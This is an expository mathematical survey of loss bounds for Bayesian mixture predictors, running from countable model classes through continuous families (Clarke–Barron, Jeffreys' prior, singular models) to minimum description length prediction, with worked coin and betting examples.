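# Loss bounds for Bayesian mixture predictors over countable and continuous model classes

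## A countable class of models: the bound ln(1/w_μ) and what it implies for losses

Sequence prediction means forecasting the next symbol of a sequence from the symbols before it, such as tomorrow's weather from past weather or the next letter of a text. A forecaster who knows the probability distribution that generates the sequence can calculate the forecast from it, but the distribution is usually unknown. A Bayesian mixture predictor takes a set of candidate distributions, gives each a prior weight, and forecasts with their weighted average. Loss bounds are theorems that limit how much worse this predictor does than one that knows the true distribution.

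Ray Solomonoff studied mixtures over all computable distributions in papers published in 1964 and 1978. *Universal Prediction* (Merhav and Feder, 1998) surveys the information-theoretic work on prediction, where the same mathematics applies to data compression. Marcus Hutter's *General Loss Bounds for Universal Sequence Prediction* (2001) generalises Solomonoff's setting, proving loss bounds for a mixture over any countable set of distributions that includes the true one.

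### The mixture and its rival

Fix a finite alphabet, and write ν(x) for the probability, under a model ν, that the sequence starts with the string x. The model class M is a finite or countably infinite set of such models. Each ν in M has a prior weight w_ν > 0, and the weights sum to one. The Bayes mixture is

ξ(x) = Σ w_ν ν(x), with the sum over all ν in M.

Three coins land heads with probability 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, and each has a weight of 1/3 in the mixture. Someone picks one of them and tosses it repeatedly. Before the first toss, the mixture's probability of heads is 1/2. If the first toss is heads, Bayes' rule multiplies each coin's weight by the probability that coin gave to heads, then rescales, so the weights become 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2 and the next forecast is 7/12. After a second head, the weights are 1/14, 4/14 and 9/14, and the forecast is 9/14, about 0.64. In general, the posterior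 weight of ν after data x is w_ν(x) = w_ν ν(x)/ξ(x), and the mixture's next forecast is the average of all the models' forecasts under these new weights, so the predictor never has to pick a single model.

The benchmark is the informed predictor, which is given the true distribution μ and minimises expected loss under it. If the tosses come from the third coin, this predictor forecasts 3/4 from the first toss.

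The theorems assume that μ is in M, that losses lie between 0 and 1, and that predictions do not influence the data. The first assumption is the most serious (the section on computable distributions covers a μ outside M). Rescaling brings any bounded loss into [0,1]. The third assumption holds for someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella but fails for a trader whose orders move the market. The theorems do not require independence or stationarity, since the models may depend on the whole past in any way (Hutter 2007, *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*).

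### The central bound

The mixture is a sum of non-negative terms. Drop every term except the one for μ, and what remains is dominance:

ξ(x) ≥ w_μ μ(x) for every finite sequence x.

Rearrange and take logarithms. For every x that can occur under μ,

ln(μ(x)/ξ(x)) ≤ ln(1/w_μ).

No averaging has happened yet; the inequality holds sequence by sequence. Now take the expectation under μ over sequences of length n. The left side becomes the cumulative relative entropy D_n, so

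D_n = E ln(μ(x_1…x_n)/ξ(x_1…x_n)) ≤ ln(1/w_μ).

The right side does not depend on n. For the three coins it is ln 3, about 1.10 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms), for any number of tosses.

To see what this means round by round, use the chain rule. The probability of a sequence is the product of the conditional probabilities of its symbols, so the logarithm of the ratio splits into n terms, and D_n = Σ E d_t, where

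d_t = Σ_a μ(a|x_<t) ln(μ(a|x_<t)/ξ(a|x_<t))

is the relative entropy between the true and the mixture forecast at round t, given the past x_<t. Relative entropy is never negative, and it is zero only when the two forecasts coincide. The d_t are thus non-negative numbers whose infinite sum has a finite expectation. With probability one the sum itself is finite, and then d_t must go to zero.

For two symbols, with true probability p and forecast q, d_t is at least 2(p − q)². Each round in which the forecast is off by 0.1 or more therefore uses up at least 0.02 of the 1.10 nats. The expected number of such rounds is at most 55, though the bound does not limit how late they can occur.

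The ratio ξ/μ also tends to one, but only for the symbols that actually occur. Hutter's *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction* (2003) gives a two-model example in which the probability of a 1 at round t is ½t⁻³ under μ and ½t⁻² under the other model. On the all-zeros sequence, which has positive probability, the mixture's probability of a 1 goes to zero, but its ratio to the true probability grows in proportion to t.

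An expectation can hide rare bad runs. From D_n alone, Markov's inequality gives only a chance of at most 1/k that Σ d_t exceeds k times its bound. Hutter and Muchnik (2007), in *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences*, obtain far more by measuring distance differently. Let h_t = Σ_a (√ξ(a|x_<t) − √μ(a|x_<t))² be the squared Hellinger distance between the forecasts, which is never larger than d_t. Then

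E exp(½ Σ h_t) ≤ w_μ^(−1/2).

To prove the inequality, let N_t = Σ_a √(μ(a|x_<t) ξ(a|x_<t)). Expanding the square in h_t shows that N_t = 1 − h_t/2, which is at most exp(−h_t/2). Dividing √(μξ) by N_t at each round gives a probability distribution over the next symbol, and the product of these over n rounds is a distribution R over sequences. By dominance, R(x) ≥ μ(x) √w_μ exp(½ Σ h_t). Summing over all x makes the left side 1, and the inequality follows. Markov's inequality, applied to the exponential, then shows that Σ h_t exceeds ln(1/w_μ) by c or more with probability at most e^(−c/2), which is under 0.7 per cent for c = 10. There is little room to improve the constant ½, because for any constant above 1 and any mixture, the expectation is infinite for some coin.

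All this describes the position before any data. Suppose the forecaster has already observed x. From then on ξ is again a mixture over M, with the posterior weights in place of the prior ones, so the same argument shows that the expected divergence still to come is at most ln(1/w_μ(x)). Writing out the posterior weight gives

ln(1/w_μ(x)) = ln(1/w_μ) − ln(μ(x)/ξ(x)),

which is the original allowance less the excess log loss so far. If the third coin is the true one and the first two tosses are heads, the allowance falls from 1.10 to ln(14/9), about 0.44 nats. Two tails would instead raise it to ln 14, about 2.64, because the data pointed to the wrong coin. On average it falls, by exactly D_n. For the mixture over all computable distributions, Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007), in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*, bound the future loss by a complexity of μ given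 x. Hutter knew of no analogue of such a bound for general classes and priors.

### From relative entropy to losses

Under log loss, a predictor that gives probability q to the symbol that occurs has loss −ln q. The mixture's regret, its total expected loss minus that of the informed predictor, is then exactly D_n, so it never exceeds ln(1/w_μ), even though log loss is unbounded. In data compression, −ln q is an ideal code length, and Merhav and Feder call D_n the redundancy, the extra length from coding with ξ instead of μ.

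Most decisions involve other losses. Hutter's *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* gives the example of choosing between an umbrella, with loss 0.1 in sun and 0.3 in rain, and sunglasses, with loss 0 in sun and 1 in rain. The best choice switches from sunglasses to the umbrella when the probability of rain passes 1/8. Near that threshold, a tiny error in the forecast can change the action, so convergence of the forecasts does not by itself determine how much loss follows.

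The first general answer came from Merhav and Feder. Look at a single round. Let y_i be the true probability of symbol i and z_i the mixture's, let m be the informed predictor's action and s the mixture's, and let ℓ(i,s) be the loss of s when i occurs. The expected regret of the round is Σ y_i (ℓ(i,s) − ℓ(i,m)). Since s minimises expected loss under z, the sum Σ z_i (ℓ(i,m) − ℓ(i,s)) is at least zero, and adding it can only increase the total. So the regret is at most Σ (y_i − z_i)(ℓ(i,s) − ℓ(i,m)). Two losses in [0,1] differ by at most 1, which leaves Σ |y_i − z_i|. Pinsker's inequality says that this distance is at most √(2d_t). Now sum over n rounds. The square root is concave, so an average of roots is at most the root of the average (Jensen's inequality), and

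regret ≤ √(2n D_n).

This bound grows with n even when the informed predictor hardly ever loses anything, which seems wasteful. Hutter replaced n by L, the informed predictor's own total expected loss:

regret ≤ D_n + √(4L D_n + D_n²) ≤ 2D_n + 2√(L D_n).

Hutter looks for constants A and B such that, in every round, the mixture's expected loss is at most (A + 1) times the informed predictor's plus (B + 1) d_t. He reduces the problem to two symbols, shows that B = 1/A + 1 works, sums over the rounds and picks the best A. This proves the looser bound, 2D_n + 2√(L D_n), in full. The sharper bound needs B = A/4 + 1/A. In the 2003 paper he postpones the proof that this B works, which he describes as long and partly dependent on numerical or graphical analysis.

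Four years later Hutter gave a complete proof, about a page long, of a related result: (√L_ξ − √L)² ≤ 2 Σ E h_t ≤ 2D_n, where L_ξ is the mixture's loss. Expanding this gives L_ξ − L ≤ 2D_n + 2√(2L D_n), which is worse by a factor of √2 in the main term. When the forecasts are close together, h_t is about half of d_t, so the bound in terms of h_t recovers that factor.

For example, suppose M contains 1,024 equally weighted models, n = 1,000, and the informed predictor's expected loss is L = 100. Then D_n is at most ln 1,024, or 6.93 nats. The table gives the resulting regret bounds for this value of L and two others.

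| L | Merhav and Feder: √(2n D_n) | Hutter: 2D_n + 2√(L D_n) | Hutter, sharper: D_n + √(4L D_n + D_n²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 118 | 13.9 | 13.9 |
| 100 | 118 | 66.5 | 60.0 |
| 500 | 118 | 131.6 | 124.9 |

At L = 100, the sharper bound guarantees that the mixture's expected loss is at most 160, which is 60.0 more than L. The bound on this excess grows slowly with the size of the class. With 1,024² models, a little over a million, D_n can be twice as large, and the bound on the excess rises to 89.6. Hutter's bounds lose their advantage at about L = n/2, where the informed predictor does no better than flipping a fair coin.

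Hutter's optimality paper illustrates the bound with a betting game. A dealer has two dice, one with two black and four white faces and the other with the reverse, and chooses between them by some fixed rule. A bet costs 3 dollars and returns 5 if the colour is right, so a bettor who knows the rule makes a third of a dollar per round on average. The loss bound implies that the mixture bettor's expected profit is positive once n exceeds 330 D_n. With 1,024 equally likely rules, that is about 2,290 rounds. This is a long time to find one rule among a thousand, but the noise of the dice is large compared with the profit per round.

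These bounds concern expected loss. In 2003 Hutter left high-probability bounds on the actual loss to future work. Frey, Manton and Zhu (2026), in *Online Prediction of Stochastic Sequences with High Probability Regret Bounds*, prove that over a known horizon of T rounds, the actual regret per round is at most of order 1/√(Tδ) with probability at least 1 − δ. They also prove that no bound of this form can have a better exponent on δ without further assumptions. Cutting the permitted failure rate from 4 to 1 per cent therefore doubles the bound, a much larger increase than under the exponential tail for Σ h_t. For expected regret per round under a general bounded loss, 1/√T is still the best rate they know of.

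### Deterministic sequences

If μ gives probability one to a single sequence, the informed predictor makes no errors, and a direct argument gives a tighter error bound than the general ones. Suppose the mixture predictor predicts its most probable symbol and is wrong. The symbol that occurred had a mixture probability no larger than that of the predicted symbol, hence at most 1/2, so the log loss in that round was at least ln 2. Since total log loss is at most ln(1/w_μ), the predictor makes at most log₂(1/w_μ) errors, regardless of the sequence's length. For the class of 1,024 models, this bound is 10, compared with 13.9 from the general bound. Each error also at least doubles the posterior weight of the true sequence, which can double at most ten times because it starts at 1/1,024 and cannot exceed 1.

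No deterministic predictor can guarantee fewer than ten errors when M consists of 1,024 binary sequences, one for each possible string of ten opening bits. Whatever it predicts, its first ten predictions are all wrong for some sequence in M.

### How tight the bounds are

The comparison is more delicate for random data, and Hutter settles it with a similar construction. The class contains 2^n equally weighted models, one for each string a of n bits. Under model a, the tosses are independent, and the t-th toss equals a_t with probability (1 + ε)/2. Because the weights are equal, past tosses carry no information about the next bias. The biases therefore cancel, and the mixture assigns probability 1/2 to each symbol in every round.

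For n = 1,000 and ε = 0.2, the informed predictor makes 400 errors in expectation. The mixture predictor gives 0 and 1 equal probability at every step. If it always breaks the tie by predicting 0 and the true string a is all ones, its expected number of errors is 600, a regret of 200. Hutter's error bound has the same form as his sharper loss bound, but replaces D_n with the smaller quantity S_n, the expected total of squared differences between the forecasts. Here S_n = 20, so the bound is 20 + √(4·400·20 + 20²) = 200, which equals the regret. Averaged over all strings a, every predictor has 500 expected errors, so for some a its regret is at least 100, half the bound. Hutter did not know whether this factor-of-two gap could be closed.

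The example shows that regret can be as large as S_n or D_n allows, but ln(1/w_μ) is a poor estimate of D_n here, since D_n is about 20 nats and ln(1/w_μ) is 693. Hutter has a second construction with only two models, whose biases shrink over time. When the true model has a small enough weight, the mixture's regret grows like √(E ln(1/w_μ)) / ln n, where E is the informed predictor's expected number of errors. Regret in this construction therefore does depend on the prior weight through √(ln(1/w_μ)), up to the factor of ln n.

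Regret can grow with n under losses with a threshold, such as counting errors or choosing between umbrella and sunglasses. Under log loss, it never exceeds ln(1/w_μ). Under square loss, if the true probability of a 1 is p and the forecast is q, the expected loss is p(1 − p) + (p − q)². The regret of the round is therefore (p − q)², and the total is at most half of ln(1/w_μ), or 3.5 for the class of 1,024. Even for error counts on binary data, regret is at most ln(1/w_μ)/ε² if the true probabilities always differ from 1/2 by more than ε. With ε = 0.1, this bound is 693, which is too large to be useful at n = 1,000 but does not grow with n.

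### What optimality says about the weights

Hutter shows that the mixture predictor is Pareto optimal for expected loss, meaning that no other predictor does at least as well under every model in M and better under at least one. If such a predictor existed, the weighted sum of its expected losses under the models would be strictly below the mixture predictor's, because every weight is positive. But this weighted sum is the expected loss under ξ, which the mixture predictor minimises by definition.

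The argument requires only that the weights be positive. Pareto optimality therefore holds for a prior that puts 99.9 per cent of its weight on one unusual model as well as for a uniform prior, so it gives no basis for choosing between them. It does limit how much a predictor can improve on the mixture under one model by doing worse under another. If a predictor's loss exceeds the mixture's by Δ under model λ, and by nothing under any other model, its loss under another model η can be lower than the mixture's by at most Δ w_λ/w_η. The loss bounds are more useful for choosing a prior, since each of them improves as w_μ grows. But the weights must sum to one, so a better guarantee for one model means a worse one for others. Solomonoff's theory favours simpler models by setting w_ν = 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes ν.

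## A continuous family of models: a coin of unknown bias

Suppose the coin's probability of heads, θ, can be any number between 0 and 1 instead of one of three. The prior is then a density w(θ), and the mixture is an integral in place of a sum:

ξ(x) = ∫ w(θ) ν_θ(x) dθ.

A density gives probability zero to every value of θ, including the true value θ0. So w_μ is zero, ln(1/w_μ) is infinite, and the bound for countable classes is useless. The mixture still predicts well because it contains many coins almost indistinguishable from the true one.

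### Keeping a neighbourhood

For a countable class, the proof kept one term of the sum. Here it has to keep a small region around θ0. Sancetta (2012), in *Universality of Bayesian Predictions*, gives a version that holds for every n and needs no smoothness. Let B be the set of parameters θ for which the relative entropy between ν_θ0 and ν_θ over n rounds is at most δ, and let w(B) be its prior probability. Then

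D_n ≤ δ + ln(1/w(B)).

The proof drops the part of the integral outside B. Inside B, by Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of the average likelihood is at least the average of the logarithms, which in expectation is at most δ below ln μ(x).

The relative entropy between a fair coin and one whose bias differs by a small amount e is about 2e² per toss, or 2ne² over n tosses. This is at most 1/2 when e is at most 1/(2√n). For n = 1,000, B is the interval from 0.484 to 0.516. A uniform prior gives B probability 0.032, so the bound is 0.5 + 3.45 = 3.95 nats.

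With d parameters, the region is about n^(−1/2) wide in each of d directions, so its prior probability shrinks like n^(−d/2) and the bound grows like (d/2) ln n. Hutter explains the same term by counting binary digits. Since n observations determine each parameter only to within about n^(−1/2), roughly ½ log₂ n binary digits per parameter are enough, and each digit adds ln 2 nats to the bound.

### The Clarke–Barron formula

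The neighbourhood argument gets the growth rate right but is careless about the constant. Clarke and Barron (1990), in *Information-theoretic asymptotics of Bayes methods*, found the asymptotic form (d/2) ln n + c. Krattenthaler and Slater, in *Asymptotic Redundancies for Universal Quantum Coding*, restate the full result for independent, identically distributed data:

D_n = ln(1/w(θ0)) + (d/2) ln(n/2πe) + ½ ln det J(θ0) + o(1),

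where o(1) stands for a remainder that vanishes as n grows.

The first term is the earlier ln(1/w_μ) with a density in place of a probability. The second is the loss from estimating d parameters to the accuracy that the data allow. In the third, J is the Fisher information, a d × d matrix with entries −E ∂² ln ν_θ(x)/∂θ_i∂θ_j for a single observation x. It measures how sharply the log-likelihood curves around the true parameter. The more sharply it curves, the smaller the region of parameters that predict as well as θ0. For a coin, J = 1/(θ(1 − θ)), which is 4 at θ = 1/2 and 11.1 at θ = 0.9.

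Describing the coin by √θ instead of θ multiplies both w and √det J by the same factor, so the changes in the first and third terms cancel and D_n stays the same.

The formula requires θ0 to lie in the interior of the parameter set, the likelihood to be smooth there, J to be invertible, and the prior density to be continuous and positive at θ0. These conditions are needed because the proof approximates the likelihood near its peak by a Gaussian and integrates that. If θ0 is on the boundary, part of the Gaussian lies outside the parameter set, and if J is not invertible, the Gaussian is infinitely wide in some direction.

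Hutter's bound for continuous classes has 2π where Clarke and Barron have 2πe, which makes it larger by d/2. For the fair coin at n = 1,000, it gives 3.23 nats instead of 2.73. The difference comes from noise in the data. The best-fitting parameter θ̂ always gives the observed sequence at least as high a probability as the true parameter θ0 does. *An Integral Representation of the Logarithmic Function with Applications in Information Theory* (2019) quotes the standard result for finite alphabets that the logarithm of the ratio of these probabilities tends to half a chi-squared variable with d degrees of freedom, whose mean is d/2. The mixture's excess log loss over θ̂ contains the term (d/2) ln(n/2π). Its excess over θ0 is smaller by d/2 on average, because θ0 fits worse than θ̂ by that amount. Hutter's proof takes expectations of the log-likelihoods before integrating, so its bound does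 not include this reduction.

The 2π bound extends to dependent data. Hutter sketched the proof in 2003, and Lattimore and Hutter (2014), in *Asymptotics of Continuous Bayes for Non-i.i.d. Sources*, carried it out for sources that may be both dependent and non-stationary, with J replaced by its average over the n rounds. For example, a Markov chain on N states has N(N − 1) free transition probabilities, so D_n grows like (N(N − 1)/2) ln n.

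The extension also requires the curvature of the average relative entropy to vary smoothly around θ0 at the same rate for all n. Lattimore and Hutter show why with a coin whose probability of heads at round n is θ + a_n(θ − ½)², capped at 1, where a_n grows without limit. At θ0 = 1/2 the coin is fair in every round, and the Fisher information never changes. But for any other θ, the probability of heads is soon close to 1, so the region of good parameters can shrink much faster than n^(−1/2), and D_n then outgrows ½ ln n.

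### Laplace's rule

The coin with a uniform prior is simple enough to solve exactly. A sequence x of n tosses with k heads has probability

ξ(x) = ∫ θ^k (1 − θ)^(n−k) dθ = k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!

under the mixture. Dividing the value for x followed by a head by the value for x gives the forecast (k + 1)/(n + 2), which is Laplace's rule. After two heads it is 3/4, where the three-coin mixture gave 9/14. Laplace believed that the sun had risen on 1,826,213 days, Hutter recounts, and so put the chance of its failing to rise the next day at 1 in 1,826,215.

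The number of sequences with k heads is n!/(k!(n − k)!), so ξ(x) is 1/(n + 1) divided by that number. In other words, the mixture considers every head count from 0 to n equally likely. Under the true coin the head count has a binomial distribution, and taking the expectation of ln(μ(x)/ξ(x)) gives

D_n = ln(n + 1) − H,

where H is the entropy of that binomial distribution in nats. For a fair coin and n = 1,000 this is 6.91 − 4.18 = 2.73, and for n = 1,000,000 it is 6.18. The Clarke–Barron formula gives the same figures to two decimals. A thousand times more data costs only 3.45 nats more.

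Laplace's rule also has a guarantee for individual rounds, which the general theory for countable classes lacks. *Prediction of Large Alphabet Processes and Its Application to Adaptive Source Coding* proves that after t tosses the expected relative entropy of the next forecast is at most 1/(t + 1) nats, for a coin of any bias. For a bias strictly between 0 and 1, the typical value is about half that, 1/(2t), and these terms add up to about ½ ln n over n tosses.

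### Jeffreys' prior and the worst case

Under the uniform prior, D_n depends on the coin's bias. At n = 1,000 it is 2.73 nats for a fair coin but 3.56 for one with θ = 0.95, where J is larger. In the asymptotic formula, θ0 enters only through the ratio √det J(θ0)/w(θ0), so D_n is the same for every θ0 if the prior density is proportional to √det J, which is Jeffreys' prior. For the coin, this prior is w(θ) = 1/(π√(θ(1 − θ))), the forecast becomes (k + ½)/(n + 1), and D_n is ½ ln(n/2πe) + ln π. At n = 1,000 this gives 3.18 nats for every interior bias for which n is large enough for the asymptotic formula to apply.

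Equal cost is also the best possible worst case. Take any predictor and average its D_n over biases drawn from Jeffreys' prior. The Jeffreys mixture minimises this average, and since its cost is constant, its average is 3.18. Every rival therefore averages at least 3.18, and its worst case can be no better than its average. Statisticians call such a prior least favourable. As Krattenthaler and Slater report, Clarke and Barron proved that for a closed and bounded set K of parameters in the interior, Jeffreys' prior on K is asymptotically the only continuous and positive prior with this property. The minimax value is

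(d/2) ln(n/2πe) + ln ∫_K √det J(θ) dθ.

The integral depends on how much the forecaster knows about the range of θ. It is π over all biases, but 0.40 if the forecaster knows that θ lies between 0.4 and 0.6. At n = 1,000, this knowledge lowers the minimax excess loss from 3.18 to about 1.13 nats. The reduction is about two nats at any large n.

Barron and Xie later extended the result to the full range of biases, as *Sequential Universal Modeling for Non-Binary Sequences with Constrained Distributions* (2020) recounts. They had to change the prior because Jeffreys' prior gives too large a loss at the boundary. For a coin that always lands heads, the loss is about ½ ln(πn), or 4.03 nats at n = 1,000. Priors with slightly more weight near 0 and 1 correct this.

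A stricter test drops the expectation and compares the mixture with the best-fitting parameter on the worst single sequence. Takeuchi and Barron (2024), in *Asymptotically Minimax Regret by Bayes Mixtures*, find that the minimax value then has 2π in place of 2πe, which makes 3.68 nats for the coin. For exponential families, a group that includes coins and Gaussians, the Jeffreys mixture attains this value as long as θ̂ stays away from the boundary. For other smooth families no prior confined to the family is good enough, since on some sequences the observed curvature of the log-likelihood differs from its expected value J. Takeuchi and Barron repair this by adding a small weight on distributions just outside the family. (Normalised maximum likelihood, which the next section takes up, solves the worst-case problem directly.)

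### A coin that always lands heads

The formula fails at θ0 = 1 because θ0 is on the boundary and J is infinite. The exact expression for the uniform prior still works. The head count is certain, so its entropy is zero, which gives D_n = ln(n + 1), or 6.91 nats at n = 1,000. D_n therefore grows as ln n instead of ½ ln n, even though this case looks the easiest to learn.

The remedy is to treat "always heads" as a separate model with prior probability 1/2 and spread the other half uniformly over [0,1]. By dominance, the excess loss at θ0 = 1 is then at most ln 2 for a sequence of any length. At every other bias, the new mixture assigns each sequence at least half the probability that the uniform mixture assigned, so the excess loss rises by at most ln 2. Sancetta proves more generally that combining several families adds at most ln(1/m) to the excess loss, where m is the prior probability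 of the family that contains the true model.

The costs in nats at n = 1,000 are as follows.

| True probability of heads | Uniform prior | Jeffreys' prior | Half on "always heads", half uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.73 | 3.18 | 3.42 |
| 0.9 | 3.24 | 3.18 | 3.93 |
| 0.95 | 3.56 | 3.18 | 4.25 |
| 1 | 6.91 | 4.03 | 0.69 |

Philosophers know the last row as a problem about confirming universal laws. If heads stands for a black raven, the law "all ravens are black" is the hypothesis θ = 1. Hutter points out that under a uniform prior this hypothesis has probability zero before any observation and after any number of them. Restating the law as "every raven in the sequence will be black" does not help, because after n black ravens the probability that the next m are also black is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1), which goes to zero as m grows. With n = 1,000, this probability is about one half for the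 next thousand ravens and about one in a thousand for the next million.

The total loss grows without bound for the same reason that the law "all ravens are black" is never confirmed. Given the black ravens already seen, the probability that every later raven is black is the limit of the probability ξ assigns to longer and longer black runs, divided by the probability it assigns to the run so far. This limit is positive exactly when ξ stays above some positive number along the run, or equivalently when total log loss stays bounded. With half the prior on θ = 1, the posterior probability of the law after 1,000 black ravens is 1,001/1,002. The probability that the next raven is not black is then 1/1,002², compared with 1/1,002 under Laplace's rule. If a non-black raven appears, the posterior probability of the law falls to zero and the forecasts return to Laplace's rule.

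One could object that the law "all ravens are black" doesn't need a point mass, because we should believe only that "at least 99.9 per cent of ravens are black", which the uniform prior does confirm. Hutter grants that this is not unreasonable but prefers the point mass, and would add others at special values such as 1/2 for a fair coin. Taken to its limit, this approach gives positive probability to every computable θ, as discussed further in the section on computable distributions.

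A softer option than a point mass is a density that goes to infinity at the special value. Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026), in *Horseshoe Priors and MDP*, study one that statisticians use when there are many unknown means and most are zero. Near zero, this density grows like −ln|θ|. A neighbourhood of width n^(−1/2) then has prior probability of order n^(−1/2) ln n, so a fixed prior of this kind reduces the loss at zero by only about ln ln n, whereas a point mass removes the whole ½ ln n. The much larger gains that Polson and colleagues describe depend on a second parameter, which narrows the prior as non-zero means become rarer.

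No prior or other method can extend such savings to most parameters. *Information theory and superefficiency* (Barron and Hengartner, 1998) builds on Jorma Rissanen's theorem that no code has redundancy asymptotically below (d/2) ln n except on a set of parameters of measure zero. The special values with point masses form such a set.

Polson and Zantedeschi (2026), in *E-Values, Bayes Risk, Dual Role of Markov's Inequality*, recall a related result of A. P. Dawid about single sequences. Given any rival distribution Q, for almost every θ the rival's lead over the mixture in total log loss stays bounded with probability one. This is because Q(x)/ξ(x) behaves under ξ like the capital of a gambler in a fair game who can never go into debt, and such capital converges to a finite value. The informed predictor for one particular bias does gain an unbounded lead, but only if the coin has exactly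 that bias.

### Singular models

The formula also fails when J is not invertible. The bound then grows more slowly, because more parameters predict about as well as θ0. For a coin whose probability of heads is ½ + θ³, with θ0 = 0, the relative entropy per toss grows like θ⁶, so the region of good parameters has width n^(−1/6) and the bound grows like (1/6) ln n instead of ½ ln n. Lattimore and Hutter show that, in general, if the relative entropy is flat up to order q in every direction, the bound grows like (d/q) ln n. The coin in this example differs from an ordinary coin of unknown bias only in its prior, since a uniform density for θ corresponds to a density for the probability of heads that is infinite at ½.

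In neural networks the flat region has a different shape. For example, a network with a single hidden unit might output a·tanh(bz) for input z. If the true output is zero plus noise, then either a or b is zero, and when a is zero the data carry no information about b. The good parameters form a cross in the (a, b) plane, where |ab| is at most of order n^(−1/2). For a and b uniform on [−1,1], the probability that |ab| ≤ ε is ε(1 + ln(1/ε)). The excess loss is therefore about ½ ln n − ln ln n, which is less than the ln n that (d/2) ln n gives for two parameters.

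Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory covers such cases in general. Under its conditions, D_n grows like λ ln n, where λ measures how fast the prior probability of the good region shrinks. With a positive prior density, λ is at most d/2, and it equals d/2 in regular models. In the example, λ is 1/2. The parameter count can therefore greatly overstate D_n for a Bayesian mixture over a large network's parameters, but finding λ requires analyzing the geometry around the true function.

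### What the growth of D_n does to losses

The bounds that convert D_n into other losses do not require a countable class, so they also hold for the new D_n. Merhav and Feder's bound limits the average regret per round to √(2D_n/n). With Jeffreys' prior and a coin of any interior bias, this bound is 0.080 at n = 1,000 and 0.0036 at n = 1,000,000. It goes to zero like √(ln n/n), slightly slower than the 1/√n rate for a countable class.

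Sancetta extends this to unbounded losses, such as squared error with occasional large outliers. If the losses have uniformly bounded second moments, the average regret still vanishes, but the guaranteed rate slows to the fourth root of D_n/n.

For a simple coin, these guarantees are far from tight. Suppose θ = 0.9 and the loss counts wrong guesses. The informed predictor expects 100 errors in 1,000 tosses, and Hutter's sharper bound limits the Jeffreys mixture to 39 more in expectation. The mixture guesses whichever side has come up more often. Even if it picks the less likely side at every tie, its expected regret is about 1.1 errors, most of it from the first toss.

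## Predicting with one selected model: minimum description length

Predicting with a Bayes mixture requires updating every model in the class, which often takes too much computation. The usual shortcut is to select one model and predict with it. Minimum description length (MDL), which Rissanen introduced in 1978, selects the model that gives the shortest description of the data. Poland and Hutter observe in *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction* (2005) that training a neural network with a complexity penalty amounts to an approximate search for such a model.

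### Probabilities as code lengths

In a prefix-free code, no codeword is the beginning of another, so codewords can follow each other without separators. By the Kraft inequality, a prefix-free binary code with lengths ℓ(x) exists exactly when the sum of 2^(−ℓ(x)) is at most 1. Any distribution ν therefore yields a code that encodes x in log₂(1/ν(x)) bits, rounded up. Ignoring the rounding, this length is ln(1/ν(x)) nats. The prior is a distribution over models, so encoding model ν likewise takes ln(1/w_ν) nats.

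A two-part code names a model and then encodes the data with it. Two-part MDL selects the model that minimises the total,

ln(1/w_ν) + ln(1/ν(x)).

Minimising the two-part code length is the same as maximising w_ν ν(x), so the selected model also has the highest posterior probability. If ϱ(x) denotes the maximum value of w_ν ν(x), the shortest two-part code for x has length ln(1/ϱ(x)).

The mixture ξ(x) is the sum of all the terms w_ν ν(x), and a sum of non-negative terms is at least as large as its largest term. Hence ξ(x) ≥ ϱ(x), and

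ln(1/ξ(x)) ≤ ln(1/ϱ(x)) on every sequence x.

The two-part code is longer than the mixture code by ln(1/p) nats, where p is the posterior probability of the selected model. For the three coins after two heads, the selected coin has posterior probability 9/14, so the difference is ln(14/9). The two-part code takes 1.67 nats and the mixture code takes 1.23.

Two-part MDL is still a good code. Since the true distribution μ is one of the candidates, ln(1/ϱ(x)) is at most ln(1/w_μ) + ln(1/μ(x)), so the excess code length obeys the same bound as the mixture's. For the mixture, this also bounds the prediction loss, because by the chain rule its code length equals the sum of its log losses over all rounds. This equality does not hold for two-part MDL, because the encoder chooses a model after seeing the whole sequence, while a forecaster at round t must choose after seeing only t − 1 symbols.

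### Three ways to forecast

Poland and Hutter distinguish three predictors. Let ν^x be the model that MDL selects after data x, and let a be a possible next symbol.

- The static predictor forecasts with the selected model: ν^x(a|x). This is the usual method in practice.
- The dynamic predictor finds the best description of x followed by a, separately for each a, and forecasts ϱ(xa)/ϱ(x). These numbers can add up to more than one, since each continuation may have its own best model, so the forecaster rescales them.
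- The hybrid predictor does the same but drops the weights: ν^xa(xa)/ν^x(x).

The hybrid predictor can fail to converge when the selected model keeps changing. Suppose the truth is a fair coin with weight 2/3, and a second model with weight 1/3 gives heads for certain on the first toss and is fair afterwards. If the first toss is heads, the two products w_ν ν(x) are equal from then on. If the forecaster breaks the tie in favour of each model in turn, the static and dynamic predictors still give 1/2, but the hybrid predictor gives both heads and tails a "probability" of 1 in one round and 1/4 in the next.

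Always preferring the larger weight fixes this case, but not all cases. Poland and Hutter construct a model that, with probability at least 3/4, overtakes the fair coin and falls behind it again infinitely often. They also prove that the selection eventually stops changing, with probability one, if every model treats the symbols as independent and never gives a symbol a positive probability below some fixed level, conditions that ordinary coins meet.

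### Exponentially larger bounds

The static and dynamic predictors converge whether or not the selected model eventually stops changing. For any countable class that contains μ, Poland and Hutter bound the total expected square error, the expected sum of squared differences between the true and forecast probabilities over all symbols and rounds. The bound is 1/w_μ + ln(1/w_μ) for the rescaled dynamic predictor and 21/w_μ for the static one, compared with ln(1/w_μ) for the mixture. With 1,024 equally weighted models, the bounds are 1,031 for the rescaled dynamic predictor, 21,504 for the static one and 6.9 for the mixture.

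The proof for the dynamic predictor locates the source of the large term. Before rescaling, the forecasts multiply to ϱ(x) divided by a constant that is at most 1, so their excess log loss is at most ln(1/w_μ). Rescaling after data x adds ln(Σ_a ϱ(xa)/ϱ(x)). Since ln u ≤ u − 1, the expected addition in one round is at most

Σ_x μ(x) (Σ_a ϱ(xa) − ϱ(x))/ϱ(x).

By dominance, μ(x)/ϱ(x) is at most 1/w_μ. We factor out this bound and sum over the rounds. Each round's positive term cancels the next round's negative term, leaving at most 1/w_μ times the sum of ϱ(x) over all sequences of length n. That sum is at most 1 because ϱ never exceeds ξ.

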